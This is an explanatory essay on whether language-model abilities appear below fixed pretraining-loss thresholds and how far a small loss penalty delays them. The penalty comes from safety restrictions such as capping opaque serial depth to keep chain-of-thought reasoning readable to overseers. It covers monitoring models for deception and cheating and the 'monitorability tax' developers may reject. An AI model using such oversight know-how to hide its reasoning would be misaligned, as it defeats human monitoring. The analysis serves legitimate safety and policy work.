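# Loss thresholds for emergent abilities, and how far a small loss penalty delays them

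## Pretraining loss, scaling laws and abilities that appear abruptly

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first pretrain the network, adjusting its parameters until it predicts a huge body of text well, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The average prediction error in pretraining falls smoothly as developers use more compute, but some abilities appear abruptly. For example, a model family's score on an arithmetic test can stay near zero while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climb quickly. One explanation is that an ability appears once the prediction error drops below a particular value. If so, anything that keeps the error slightly higher, including a restriction adopted for safety, might delay the ability for a long time.

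### Next-token prediction and its loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take two positions in a text:

- The model gave the true next token probability 0.50, so the loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69 nats.
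- The model gave the true next token probability 0.05, so the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats.

The average is 1.84 nats per token. This average is called the cross-entropy, and pretraining loss is the cross-entropy on held-out text of the same kind as the training data. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is 6.3, about the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. When the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the geometric mean probability of the right token falls by about 1%.

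### How loss falls with scale

The best-known formula for this loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the price of a finite model and the third the price of finite training. E is what remains when both are infinite.

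Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP): two per parameter per token to compute the predictions, and twice that to compute the updates. A developer with a fixed budget C therefore trades a bigger model against more tokens. Minimizing L subject to 6ND = C makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substitute these into the formula and both terms turn out to shrink at the same rate, so they merge into one:

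L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *Small-Scale Experiments*. E is the irreducible loss, K·C^(−γ) is the reducible loss, and γ is the scaling exponent. The constant K absorbs A, B and the factor of 6.

The Chinchilla paper gave the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from the colors of a published figure and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. Most of the misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original optimizer had also stopped too early because the Chinchilla team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed. The refit leaves out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, which the formula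 describes poorly. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the constants.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | γ | Loss at 10^24 FLOP | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 463.3 | 12,530 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.196 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

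The three fits give losses within 0.1 nats of each other for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. However, their estimates of how much of that loss more compute could still remove differ by almost a factor of two, and this removable amount determines how much extra compute is needed to offset a loss penalty.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. That is a fair description of the term in theory, but nobody can observe E. It is estimated as the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, far beyond the largest run, and the estimate also absorbs any errors in the two power-law terms. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP. They could read losses from the figure's color scale only to within about 0.01.

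Even that standard error probably understates the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted each with the standard procedure. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, looking for the pair of fits whose predictions diverged most at 300 times the largest training compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from optimizers that stop short of the best fit, but better optimization does not eliminate it. On a synthetic dataset, the predictions of two fits provably within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

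The advice about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens has held up better. The refit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla model used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this advice still holds when the analysis is perturbed. Small runs need careful tuning, though. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only 4 hyperparameter settings at each scale, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small-scale comparisons of restricted and unrestricted models face the same problem, because a badly tuned baseline can shift the loss by more than the restriction does.

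### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that such an ability therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that this is the most widely used definition, but that researchers still dispute whether abilities really appear abruptly or only seem to because of how tests are scored.

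A standard example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2·10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters). An ability's onset is the point at which performance first rises above chance. On this test, onset took about five times as much compute for LaMDA as for GPT-3.

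Compute alone does not determine when an ability appears, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute did not, and they suggest better data and architectural differences as possible reasons. Loss could be a better measure, because it reflects improvements in data and design as well as size. Wei and colleagues also plotted scores on a 57-subject exam against perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the curves looked like those plotted against compute. But in the two model families they used, perplexity and compute were so closely correlated that the plot could not separate their effects.

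The same paper describes a case relevant to restrictions. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with about 3·10^23 FLOP of training compute. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. PaLM, with the same basic design as GPT-3, later passed the test at 2.5·10^24 FLOP. The architecture could therefore do the task, after a delay of at most about eightfold in compute.

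### Restrictions adopted for safety

A training restriction is a limit on architecture, data or training method. Its loss penalty, δ, is how much it raises pretraining loss at equal compute. The clearest current example of such a restriction is a limit on hidden reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read those steps for signs of deception or cheating. The standard architecture, the transformer, partly forces models to write these steps out. Within a single pass, information moves only upward through a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through written tokens.

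*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this point into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between one readable step and the next. In a transformer, it grows in proportion to the number of layers but only logarithmically with the length of the text, whereas in a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token, it grows in proportion to the length of the text. The paper concludes that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Redwood Research, defines a version that a company can calculate before training from the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment, so the company could commit to a cap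 in advance.

Such a cap would rule out designs such as the one in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which feeds the top layer's hidden state back into the bottom of the network along with each new token. At 1 billion parameters, models with this design had lower validation loss than standard transformers, and they matched or approached standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. Developers would lose this advantage under the cap. At equal compute the saving is smaller than in this token comparison, because training with feedback requires extra passes through the network.

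The size of the loss penalty matters because developers don't have to accept it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a visible chain of thought, all else equal. It suggests they might turn down a change that would slightly increase capability if it made the reasoning much harder to read. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, calls the overall burden of such choices the "monitorability tax". Everyone might be better off if all developers accepted this tax, but each has reason to fear being outcompeted, and a larger tax takes more coordination to maintain. Few companies will consider a penalty of 0.02 nats slight if it means that an important ability arrives only after several times as much compute.

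### The argument in three premises

That worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. An ability appears when pretraining loss falls below a threshold, η, specific to that ability.
2. The restriction raises loss by δ at equal compute and leaves η where it was.
3. Loss falls slowly as compute grows.

Therefore a small loss penalty delays the ability by a large factor of compute.

The first premise generalizes a pattern that Du and colleagues reported in 2024. The third premise is the least controversial. The delay factor is the compute at onset with the restriction divided by the compute at onset without it. With the refitted constants, increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by about 0.05. A loss penalty δ of 0.02 nats would cancel two-fifths of that second gain. The size of the delay depends on δ as a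 share of the reducible loss at the threshold, so uncertainty about the irreducible loss E makes the delay uncertain too.

The second premise also claims that a restriction leaves the loss threshold unchanged, which a measured rise in loss cannot establish. Wei and colleagues point out that a task with a given number of sequential steps might need a network with at least about that many layers. A cap on hidden depth could then directly impair performance on such a task, whatever the loss. A restriction could also raise the loss mostly on text unrelated to the ability, in which case the delay would be smaller than the argument implies.

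Delaying a useful ability gives developers a reason to refuse the restriction, but delaying a dangerous one may be the restriction's whole purpose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a restriction meant to cause such a delay, which removes individual tokens about an unwanted subject from the training data. For the largest models tested, loss on that subject was what an unfiltered model would reach with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. Both methods became more effective with scale because filtering lowered the scaling exponent on the unwanted subject, so a single fixed δ would not describe the effect. Filtering only slightly lowered multiple-choice scores on the subjects the developers wanted to keep.

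## The claim that abilities appear below a fixed loss

The argument's first premise, that an ability has a threshold loss, comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The team, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, wanted a better measure of a model's progress than its size or training compute, because a small model trained for long enough can beat a much larger one. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, with less training compute.

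Pretraining loss may not determine how well a model does on a test, because a test score depends on the model's loss on the correct answers, whereas pretraining loss is an average over many kinds of document. A model can have a low average and still do badly on one kind of text. If the training data contains nothing like the prompt, the loss on the answer may also depend on other factors, such as model size. Experiments are needed to find out whether the average predicts test scores.

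### The experiments

Du and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The models shared a training corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese), an architecture close to LLaMA's, and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The team saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) about every 43 billion tokens, tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets, and plotted each score against the checkpoint's loss.

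The table gives two correlations between score and loss. Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently the score rises as loss falls, and Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. For both, −1 is a perfect fit.

| Dataset | What it tests | When scores improve | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | From the start | −0.996 | −0.994 |
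| HellaSwag | Choosing the likely next event | From the start | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | From the start | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | From the start | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| NLPCC-KBQA | General knowledge (Chinese) | From the start | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| ClozeT | Choosing the likely next event (Chinese) | From the start | −0.986 | −0.985 |
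| C3 | Reading comprehension (Chinese) | From the start | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| CLUEWSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to (Chinese) | From the start | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| MMLU | Exams | Below a loss of about 2.2 | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Exams (Chinese) | Below a loss of about 2.2 | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | Below a loss of about 2.2 | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | Math word problems (Chinese) | Below a loss of about 2.2 | −0.948 | −0.829 |

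On every dataset, the scores of the three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss, so models with the same loss scored about the same. When the team plotted the same scores against compute, the models followed separate curves on most tasks, so loss was the better predictor.

On the last four datasets, all three models stayed at chance (25% on MMLU, where each question has four options) until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The question format doesn't explain the flat stretch, since RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions and its scores rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty is the reason, because RACE questions come with the relevant passage, whereas MMLU requires knowledge from many fields. The flat stretch remained when they scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probabilities the models gave to the options.

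However, the correlations suggest that GSM8K scores were not completely flat. If scores only fluctuate around chance for a long stretch, Spearman's coefficient should be well away from −1, as it was for MMLU. The same checkpoints gave −0.975 on GSM8K, so those scores were probably rising slowly before the loss fell to 2.2.

Du and colleagues also checked four tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported emergence, all from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. They dropped one because its test set was too small and its scores too noisy, and found a clear turning point in loss on the other three.

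For the other check, the team trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each had its own full learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished model. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the course of a run, and a model does best when this schedule ends with its last token. Models with equal loss again had about equal scores, whatever their size and token count.

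### The definition and its formula

Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. This keeps the form of the definition by Wei and colleagues but puts loss in the place of size. As a formula, with L for the loss and η for the threshold:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Performance here is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0, and f can be any function that rises as loss falls.

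The formula also explains why abilities seem to appear at a particular model size. The steps are:

1. With the number of training tokens fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. N₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that many tokens.
2. The ability is present when L(N) < η, which means (N₀/N)^α < η − L∞.
3. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives N₀/N < (η − L∞)^(1/α).
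4. Solving for N gives N > N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Performance is zero until models reach this size, after which adding parameters lowers the loss and raises the score. This produces the flat and then rising curves that Wei and colleagues plotted against scale.

In the Chinchilla formula, L∞ equals E + B/D^β, which is larger than the irreducible loss E because the training data is finite. The model size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the number of training tokens, D. For example, suppose an ability has a threshold of 2.10 nats. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens needs about 5 billion parameters to reach that threshold, and one trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 12 billion. With 30 billion tokens, L∞ is 2.12, so no model is large enough. This could be one reason the same ability appeared at different sizes in different model families.

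Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use a more specific formula, which they needed for forecasting an ability from smaller models that they had trained further on the task:

score = b + s·max(η − L, 0)

The score stays at a floor b until loss falls to η, then rises in a straight line with slope s. Earlier work had described scores with an exponential curve. Snell and colleagues cared more about locating the onset than about predicting later scores, so they chose two straight lines, which meet at a definite point of onset.

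The formula of Du and colleagues permits a sudden jump at the threshold, while in the corner formula the score rises gradually from the floor, as the curves in both papers do. In this literature, an ability "appears" when its score starts to improve, which can be well before it is useful. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 nats below the threshold. A model 0.02 nats below the threshold then scores 27%, only 2 points above chance. On the same assumption, once a restricted and an unrestricted model have both passed the threshold, a loss penalty of 0.02 nats leaves the restricted model 2 points behind.

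### How well the data locate a threshold

All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on MMLU, C-Eval and the two math datasets. Their results fit the theory, but they can't show at what loss models start to beat chance, because none of these models did. The evidence for a threshold at 2.2 comes from the three long runs, one for each model size. Those runs supplied roughly 200 checkpoints, but the checkpoints are far from independent, because each one is the previous one with more training.

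Results from public models did not fill this gap. Du and colleagues read LLaMA's losses and scores off the figures in Meta's paper, which covered six question-answering and commonsense tasks but not MMLU or GSM8K. Most points from the four LLaMA sizes fell on one curve, but during the first 10% of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at the same loss. One possible explanation is that Meta smoothed its published curves.

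For Pythia, a suite of open models with public checkpoints, scores plotted against loss also fall on a single curve on each of six tasks. Even the largest Pythia model, though, does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Results from both model families support a general link between loss and scores, but they can't be used to test the threshold.

Snell and colleagues tested the claim on four tasks, using public checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On each task, all three sizes began improving at about the same loss and improved similarly as loss fell further. This is a good partial replication by a different team with different models, but it did not reproduce Du and colleagues' finding that GSM8K and MMLU begin improving at about the same loss. The fitted thresholds were 1.98 for GSM8K, 1.81 for MMLU, and 1.83 for both CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether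 sentences are grammatical. The difference of 0.17 nats between GSM8K and MMLU is large. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.11.

The 2.2 threshold is meaningful only for the setup that produced it, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Snell and colleagues found that, for the same OpenLLaMA models and the same exam, MMLU, the threshold was 1.81 when they measured loss on the models' own kind of training data and 2.23 when they measured it on C4, a public collection of web pages.

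Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If two models predict a whole text equally well, but one model's tokenizer cuts it into 10% more tokens, that model might have a loss of 2.0 and the other 2.2. Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models on a shared public text, with a measure that corrects for vocabulary.

A difference in tokenizers complicates the comparison between two generations of OpenLLaMA. The second generation started to improve on MMLU at a C4 loss of 2.32, compared with 2.23 for the first. Snell and colleagues took the earlier onset as a sign of better training data, but the second generation also had a new tokenizer. If the new tokenizer split C4 into 4% fewer tokens, that alone would raise the loss per token enough to explain the difference.

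Even within one setup, the apparent threshold depends on the size of the test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a model that guesses will score within about 0.7 percentage points of 25% about 95% of the time. The C-Eval set that Du and colleagues used has 1,346 questions, which widens the margin to about 2.4 points. At the slope assumed above, a model would have to be 0.007 nats past the threshold before its MMLU score could be distinguished from guessing, and 0.024 nats past it on C-Eval. The difference is nearly as large as the 0.02-nat loss penalty in the earlier example.

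Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) examines this problem in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters.

The claim also depends on what score counts as chance. On GSM8K, giving the most common answer in the training set to every question scores 2.6%. Three of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoints had losses below the fitted GSM8K threshold but scored below 3%. By the corner formula, these models had begun to acquire the ability, but in practice they could not do math word problems.

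On some tasks, a model's score can get worse as its loss falls, which neither formula allows. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on one such task, indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the model must prefer "Mary" to "John". Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's loss fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, while its accuracy first dropped below chance and then recovered.

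### Correlate, predictor or cause

A "threshold" can mean three things, each of which claims more than the one before:

- **Correlate:** within one family of models, an ability tends to appear at about the same loss.
- **Predictor:** a threshold measured on some training runs shows when other runs will acquire the ability.
- **Cause:** lowering the loss is what produces the ability, so anything that keeps loss higher delays it.

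The experiments on Zhipu's models and OpenLLaMA are good evidence that loss correlates with the appearance of abilities, at least across model sizes. Predicting when abilities will appear under a safety restriction is harder, because the correlation has to carry over from unrestricted training runs to restricted ones.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the threshold claim on an artificial task in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained small transformers on sequences of five-number vectors. Each sequence follows its own hidden rule, a fixed matrix that turns one vector into the next. The training data switches back and forth between several sequences, and a label at each switch identifies the one that is starting or resuming. To predict the first vector after a sequence resumes, the model has to use the label to recall which sequence is resuming.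 To predict the second, it can recognize the sequence from the first vector and ignore the label.

The four models had between 212,000 and 10.7 million parameters, and the larger ones learned to recall a sequence after fewer training examples. The differences mostly disappeared when performance was plotted against loss on held-out data, measured here as squared error rather than cross-entropy. The models began to predict the first vector at a loss of about 0.065 and the second at slightly above 0.1, so each ability had its own threshold, which was roughly the same for all four models.

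The exception was the smallest model, which in one comparison began to predict the first vector at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did, a difference of nearly a third. It therefore had the ability at a loss where larger models still lacked it, which should not happen if the threshold is fixed. Size may not be the reason, since the smallest model also had the highest learning rate and the largest batches (the groups of examples used for each update). Daniels and colleagues conclude that their results match the original claim qualitatively, which seems fair, but a qualitative match is not enough to predict the effect of a small loss penalty.

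If every ability had a fixed loss threshold, different models would also acquire abilities in the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they mostly do. The study tested nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks during training. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, although the timing varied. The orders agreed when onset was defined as reaching a fixed accuracy, but not when it was defined as reaching a given fraction of the model's own best score. A common order is compatible with loss thresholds but doesn't require them, since models would also share an order if simple skills were prerequisites for complex ones. Models did usually learn tasks that combined several skills after learning the component skills.

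At least one ability seems to follow a different clock. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it, which lets the model continue a repeated pattern. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, dated their formation by fitting straight-line segments to a measure of this behavior and taking the first corner. The number of training tokens at that point closely followed

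tokens at onset = e^13.26 · b^0.63 · c^0.38

where b is the number of sequences in each update and c the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the heads form after about 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the number of sequences per update delays them by about 55% in tokens.

Model size made no significant difference, and the formula held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Larger models usually have lower loss after the same number of tokens, so if heads form after equally many tokens in small and large models, they probably form at different losses. Aoyama and colleagues did not test this directly, and small and large models may still have similar losses so early in training.

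Chance also limits how well we can predict when an ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models differing only in their random seed can gain the same ability at different points in training.

The evidence for a causal threshold is much weaker. Berti and colleagues call the findings of Du and colleagues correlational and suspect that loss and abilities have a common cause. They describe one candidate, a theory by Gu and colleagues (2025) about models trained on a mixture of web text and a small amount of text dense with facts. In this theory, a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces loss the most. A small model reduces loss more by improving on web text, so it memorizes almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Once the model is large enough, or the facts make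 up enough of the mixture, using capacity on the facts reduces loss more, and the model learns them abruptly. Capacity and the composition of the data would then control both the loss and the ability.

A particular loss can still mark a change in what a model has learned. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) tracks an internal measure of how closely a 410-million-parameter Pythia model agrees with four fully trained models from other families. Agreement stayed near zero until the model's loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, which is the loss of a simple model that predicts each token only from how often it follows the previous one. A model with a lower loss must have learned more than the frequencies of token pairs. This result comes from one model with one seed, but it shows how a threshold could be explained. Du and colleagues offer no comparable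 explanation for their threshold of 2.2.

To see how average loss affects an ability, experimenters can change the loss only indirectly, through the model's size, data, architecture or training method. A rise of 0.02 nats in the average could also mean 0.02 on every token, or 0.4 on one token in twenty and nothing on the rest. In the second case, the text that an ability depends on might not be affected.

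Some results suggest that something besides average loss matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the losses of models trained with different seeds formed a distribution with a single smooth peak, but their MMLU results split into separate clusters. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of one model that reached nearly the same perplexity in a new language but differed by up to seven points on tests.

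The experiments supporting the threshold varied model size and the amount of training data. Du and colleagues list architecture and training algorithm among the factors they did not consider, and a restriction on hidden reasoning would change these.

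## How much extra compute a small loss penalty costs

The argument's first two premises are that the ability has a threshold loss and that the restriction doesn't change it. If both are true, we can calculate the length of the delay.

### The delay factor for a constant penalty

The reducible loss at the threshold is r = η − E. We assume the restriction adds the same amount, δ, to the loss at every scale.

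1. Without the restriction, loss follows L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ). The ability appears at the compute C₀ where K·C₀^(−γ) = r, so C₀ = (K/r)^(1/γ).
2. With the restriction, loss follows L(C) = E + δ + K·C^(−γ). The ability now appears at the compute C₁ where K·C₁^(−γ) = r − δ, so C₁ = (K/(r − δ))^(1/γ).
3. Dividing the second result by the first cancels K:

delay factor = C₁/C₀ = (1 − δ/r)^(−1/γ)

The delay is long because the exponent γ is small. With the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.178, 1/γ is about 5.6. A penalty that uses up a fifth of the reducible loss therefore multiplies the required compute by 1.25^5.6, or 3.5.

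The table applies the formula to a penalty of 0.02 nats, with the refitted constants throughout.

| Reducible loss at the threshold (r) | Threshold loss (η) | Onset without the restriction (FLOP) | Penalty as a share of r | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.82 | 2·10^19 | 2% | 1.12 |
| 0.38 | 2.20 | 4·10^21 | 5% | 1.35 |
| 0.20 | 2.02 | 1·10^23 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.92 | 7·10^24 | 20% | 3.5 |
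| 0.05 | 1.87 | 3·10^26 | 40% | 17.6 |
| 0.02 | 1.84 | 6·10^28 | 100% | The ability never appears |

In the last row, the restricted model's loss levels off at E + δ, which equals the threshold, so no finite amount of compute brings the loss below it. The same holds for any threshold closer to E.

These numbers are illustrations. The second row corresponds to the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, but they measured loss on a different corpus from the one used to fit the Chinchilla constants, so 1.35 is not an estimate for MMLU. The bottom rows also extrapolate far beyond the Chinchilla runs. The largest known training run used about 5·10^26 FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. An unrestricted developer would need about 100 times that much compute to reach an ability that a 0.02-nat penalty would rule out forever.

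The formula also assumes that the developer splits extra compute optimally between a larger model and more tokens. Many developers keep the model small because small models are cheaper to run. With N fixed, only the data term of the loss can shrink, so E + A/N^α replaces E in the formula and β replaces γ. For example, a 200-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold in the fourth row after about 6 trillion tokens without the loss penalty and about 32 trillion with it. That is 5.3 times the compute, compared with 3.5 times for a developer who also enlarges the model.

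### How the result moves with E and γ

A lower scaling exponent γ lengthens every delay. The three Chinchilla fits give values of γ from 0.155 to 0.196, and at r = 0.10 the delay factor is 4.2 for the lowest value and 3.1 for the highest. The irreducible loss E has a larger effect. If E is one standard error (0.03 nats) higher than the refit's value and everything else stays the same, r falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and the delay factor rises from 3.5 to 6.6. If E is one standard error lower, the factor is 2.6.

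Changing one constant at a time exaggerates the problem somewhat, because fits with a higher E also tend to have a higher γ. Running the whole calculation with each fit is a fairer test. The result depends heavily on whether we specify an ability by the compute at which it appears or by its threshold loss.

| Fit | Delay for an ability that appears at 10^24 FLOP | Delay for an ability with η = 1.917 |
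|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.35 | 3.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 2.8 | More than 100 |

The middle column is fairly stable because the delay for a small penalty depends mainly on the slope of the loss curve at onset, which developers can observe. If loss falls by s nats for each tenfold increase in compute, the delay factor is roughly 10^(δ/s). Under the refit, s is 0.058 at 10^24 FLOP, which gives a factor of 2.2 for a penalty of 0.02 nats, close to the exact 2.35. A developer whose past runs cover the relevant range can calculate the factor without E by dividing the compute at which the unrestricted curve reaches η − δ by the compute at which it reaches η.

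The last column is unstable because the threshold of 1.917 is much closer to some of the three estimates of E than to others. Under the third fit, even an unrestricted developer would need about 10^27 FLOP to reach it. Any claim that a restriction delays some future ability a hundredfold therefore depends mostly on E, the least certain number in the calculation.

### Four forms the penalty can take

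The calculations so far assume that the restriction adds the same loss penalty at every scale, which a single measurement of δ can't confirm. Three other forms of the penalty are just as simple. In the table, p is the penalty as a share of reducible loss, w is the factor by which the restriction increases compute, γ′ is a scaling exponent lower than γ, and Cₓ is the compute at which the restricted and unrestricted curves meet.

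| Form of the penalty | Loss with the restriction | Delay factor | As the threshold gets harder to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | E + δ + K·C^(−γ) | (1 − δ/r)^(−1/γ) | Grows without limit |
| Proportional to reducible loss | E + (1 + p)·K·C^(−γ) | (1 + p)^(1/γ) | Stays the same |
| Fixed waste of compute | E + K·(C/w)^(−γ) | w | Stays the same |
| Lower exponent | E + K′·C^(−γ′) | (C₀/Cₓ)^(γ/γ′ − 1) | Grows as a power of compute |

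A constant penalty makes sense when the restriction withholds something that compute can't replace. If a developer removes all text in one language from the training data, but the held-out text still contains that language, the model will predict those passages badly however large it becomes.

A fixed waste means that part of the compute budget does nothing to lower the loss. A method that spends a fifth of all training compute on extra safety computation has w = 1.25 at any scale. As long as the power law holds, a fixed waste is equivalent to a proportional penalty, with w = (1 + p)^(1/γ). A 5% rise in reducible loss is equivalent to wasting about a quarter of the budget, so every ability needs about 1.3 times as much compute. In nats, this 5% penalty shrinks as models improve, from 0.019 at a reducible loss of 0.38 to 0.005 at a reducible loss of 0.10.

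The lower exponent describes a restriction that rules out a method whose advantage grows with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses such methods as a source of faster progress. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the network for each token reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer who had to give up that design would need more compute by the same factors. In the formula, this lowers the exponent from 0.178 to 0.160. The token filter described earlier, which removes a dangerous subject from the training data, is a real restriction of this form, but only for loss on that subject.

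Theory offers little help in predicting which form a new restriction will have. The closest result, in Young's (2026) *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, concerns how much safety training reduces performance on other tasks. Young assumes that a network represents safety and each capability as directions in its internal space, and measures the reduction by how much these directions overlap. Some of the overlap comes from the data and persists at any size. The rest arises because a small network must fit many features into few dimensions, and it fades as the network gets wider, provided the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. Young suggests plotting the reduction for each task against width to tell the two apart. The same procedure would work for pretraining loss, but Young's theorem can't be used to predict the size of the constant part of a loss penalty.

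### Why small runs mislead

Developers test new methods on small models first, and at that scale all four forms can look alike. Suppose a team compares restricted and unrestricted models at about 2·10^19 FLOP, where the reducible loss is 1.0, and finds a gap of 0.02 nats. The team would naturally report that the restricted model needs 12% more compute. The table extrapolates this measurement to harder thresholds under each form. For the lower exponent, I assume the two curves meet at a hundredth of the test's compute, which makes γ′ about 0.174.

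| Form of the penalty | r = 1.0 | r = 0.38 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
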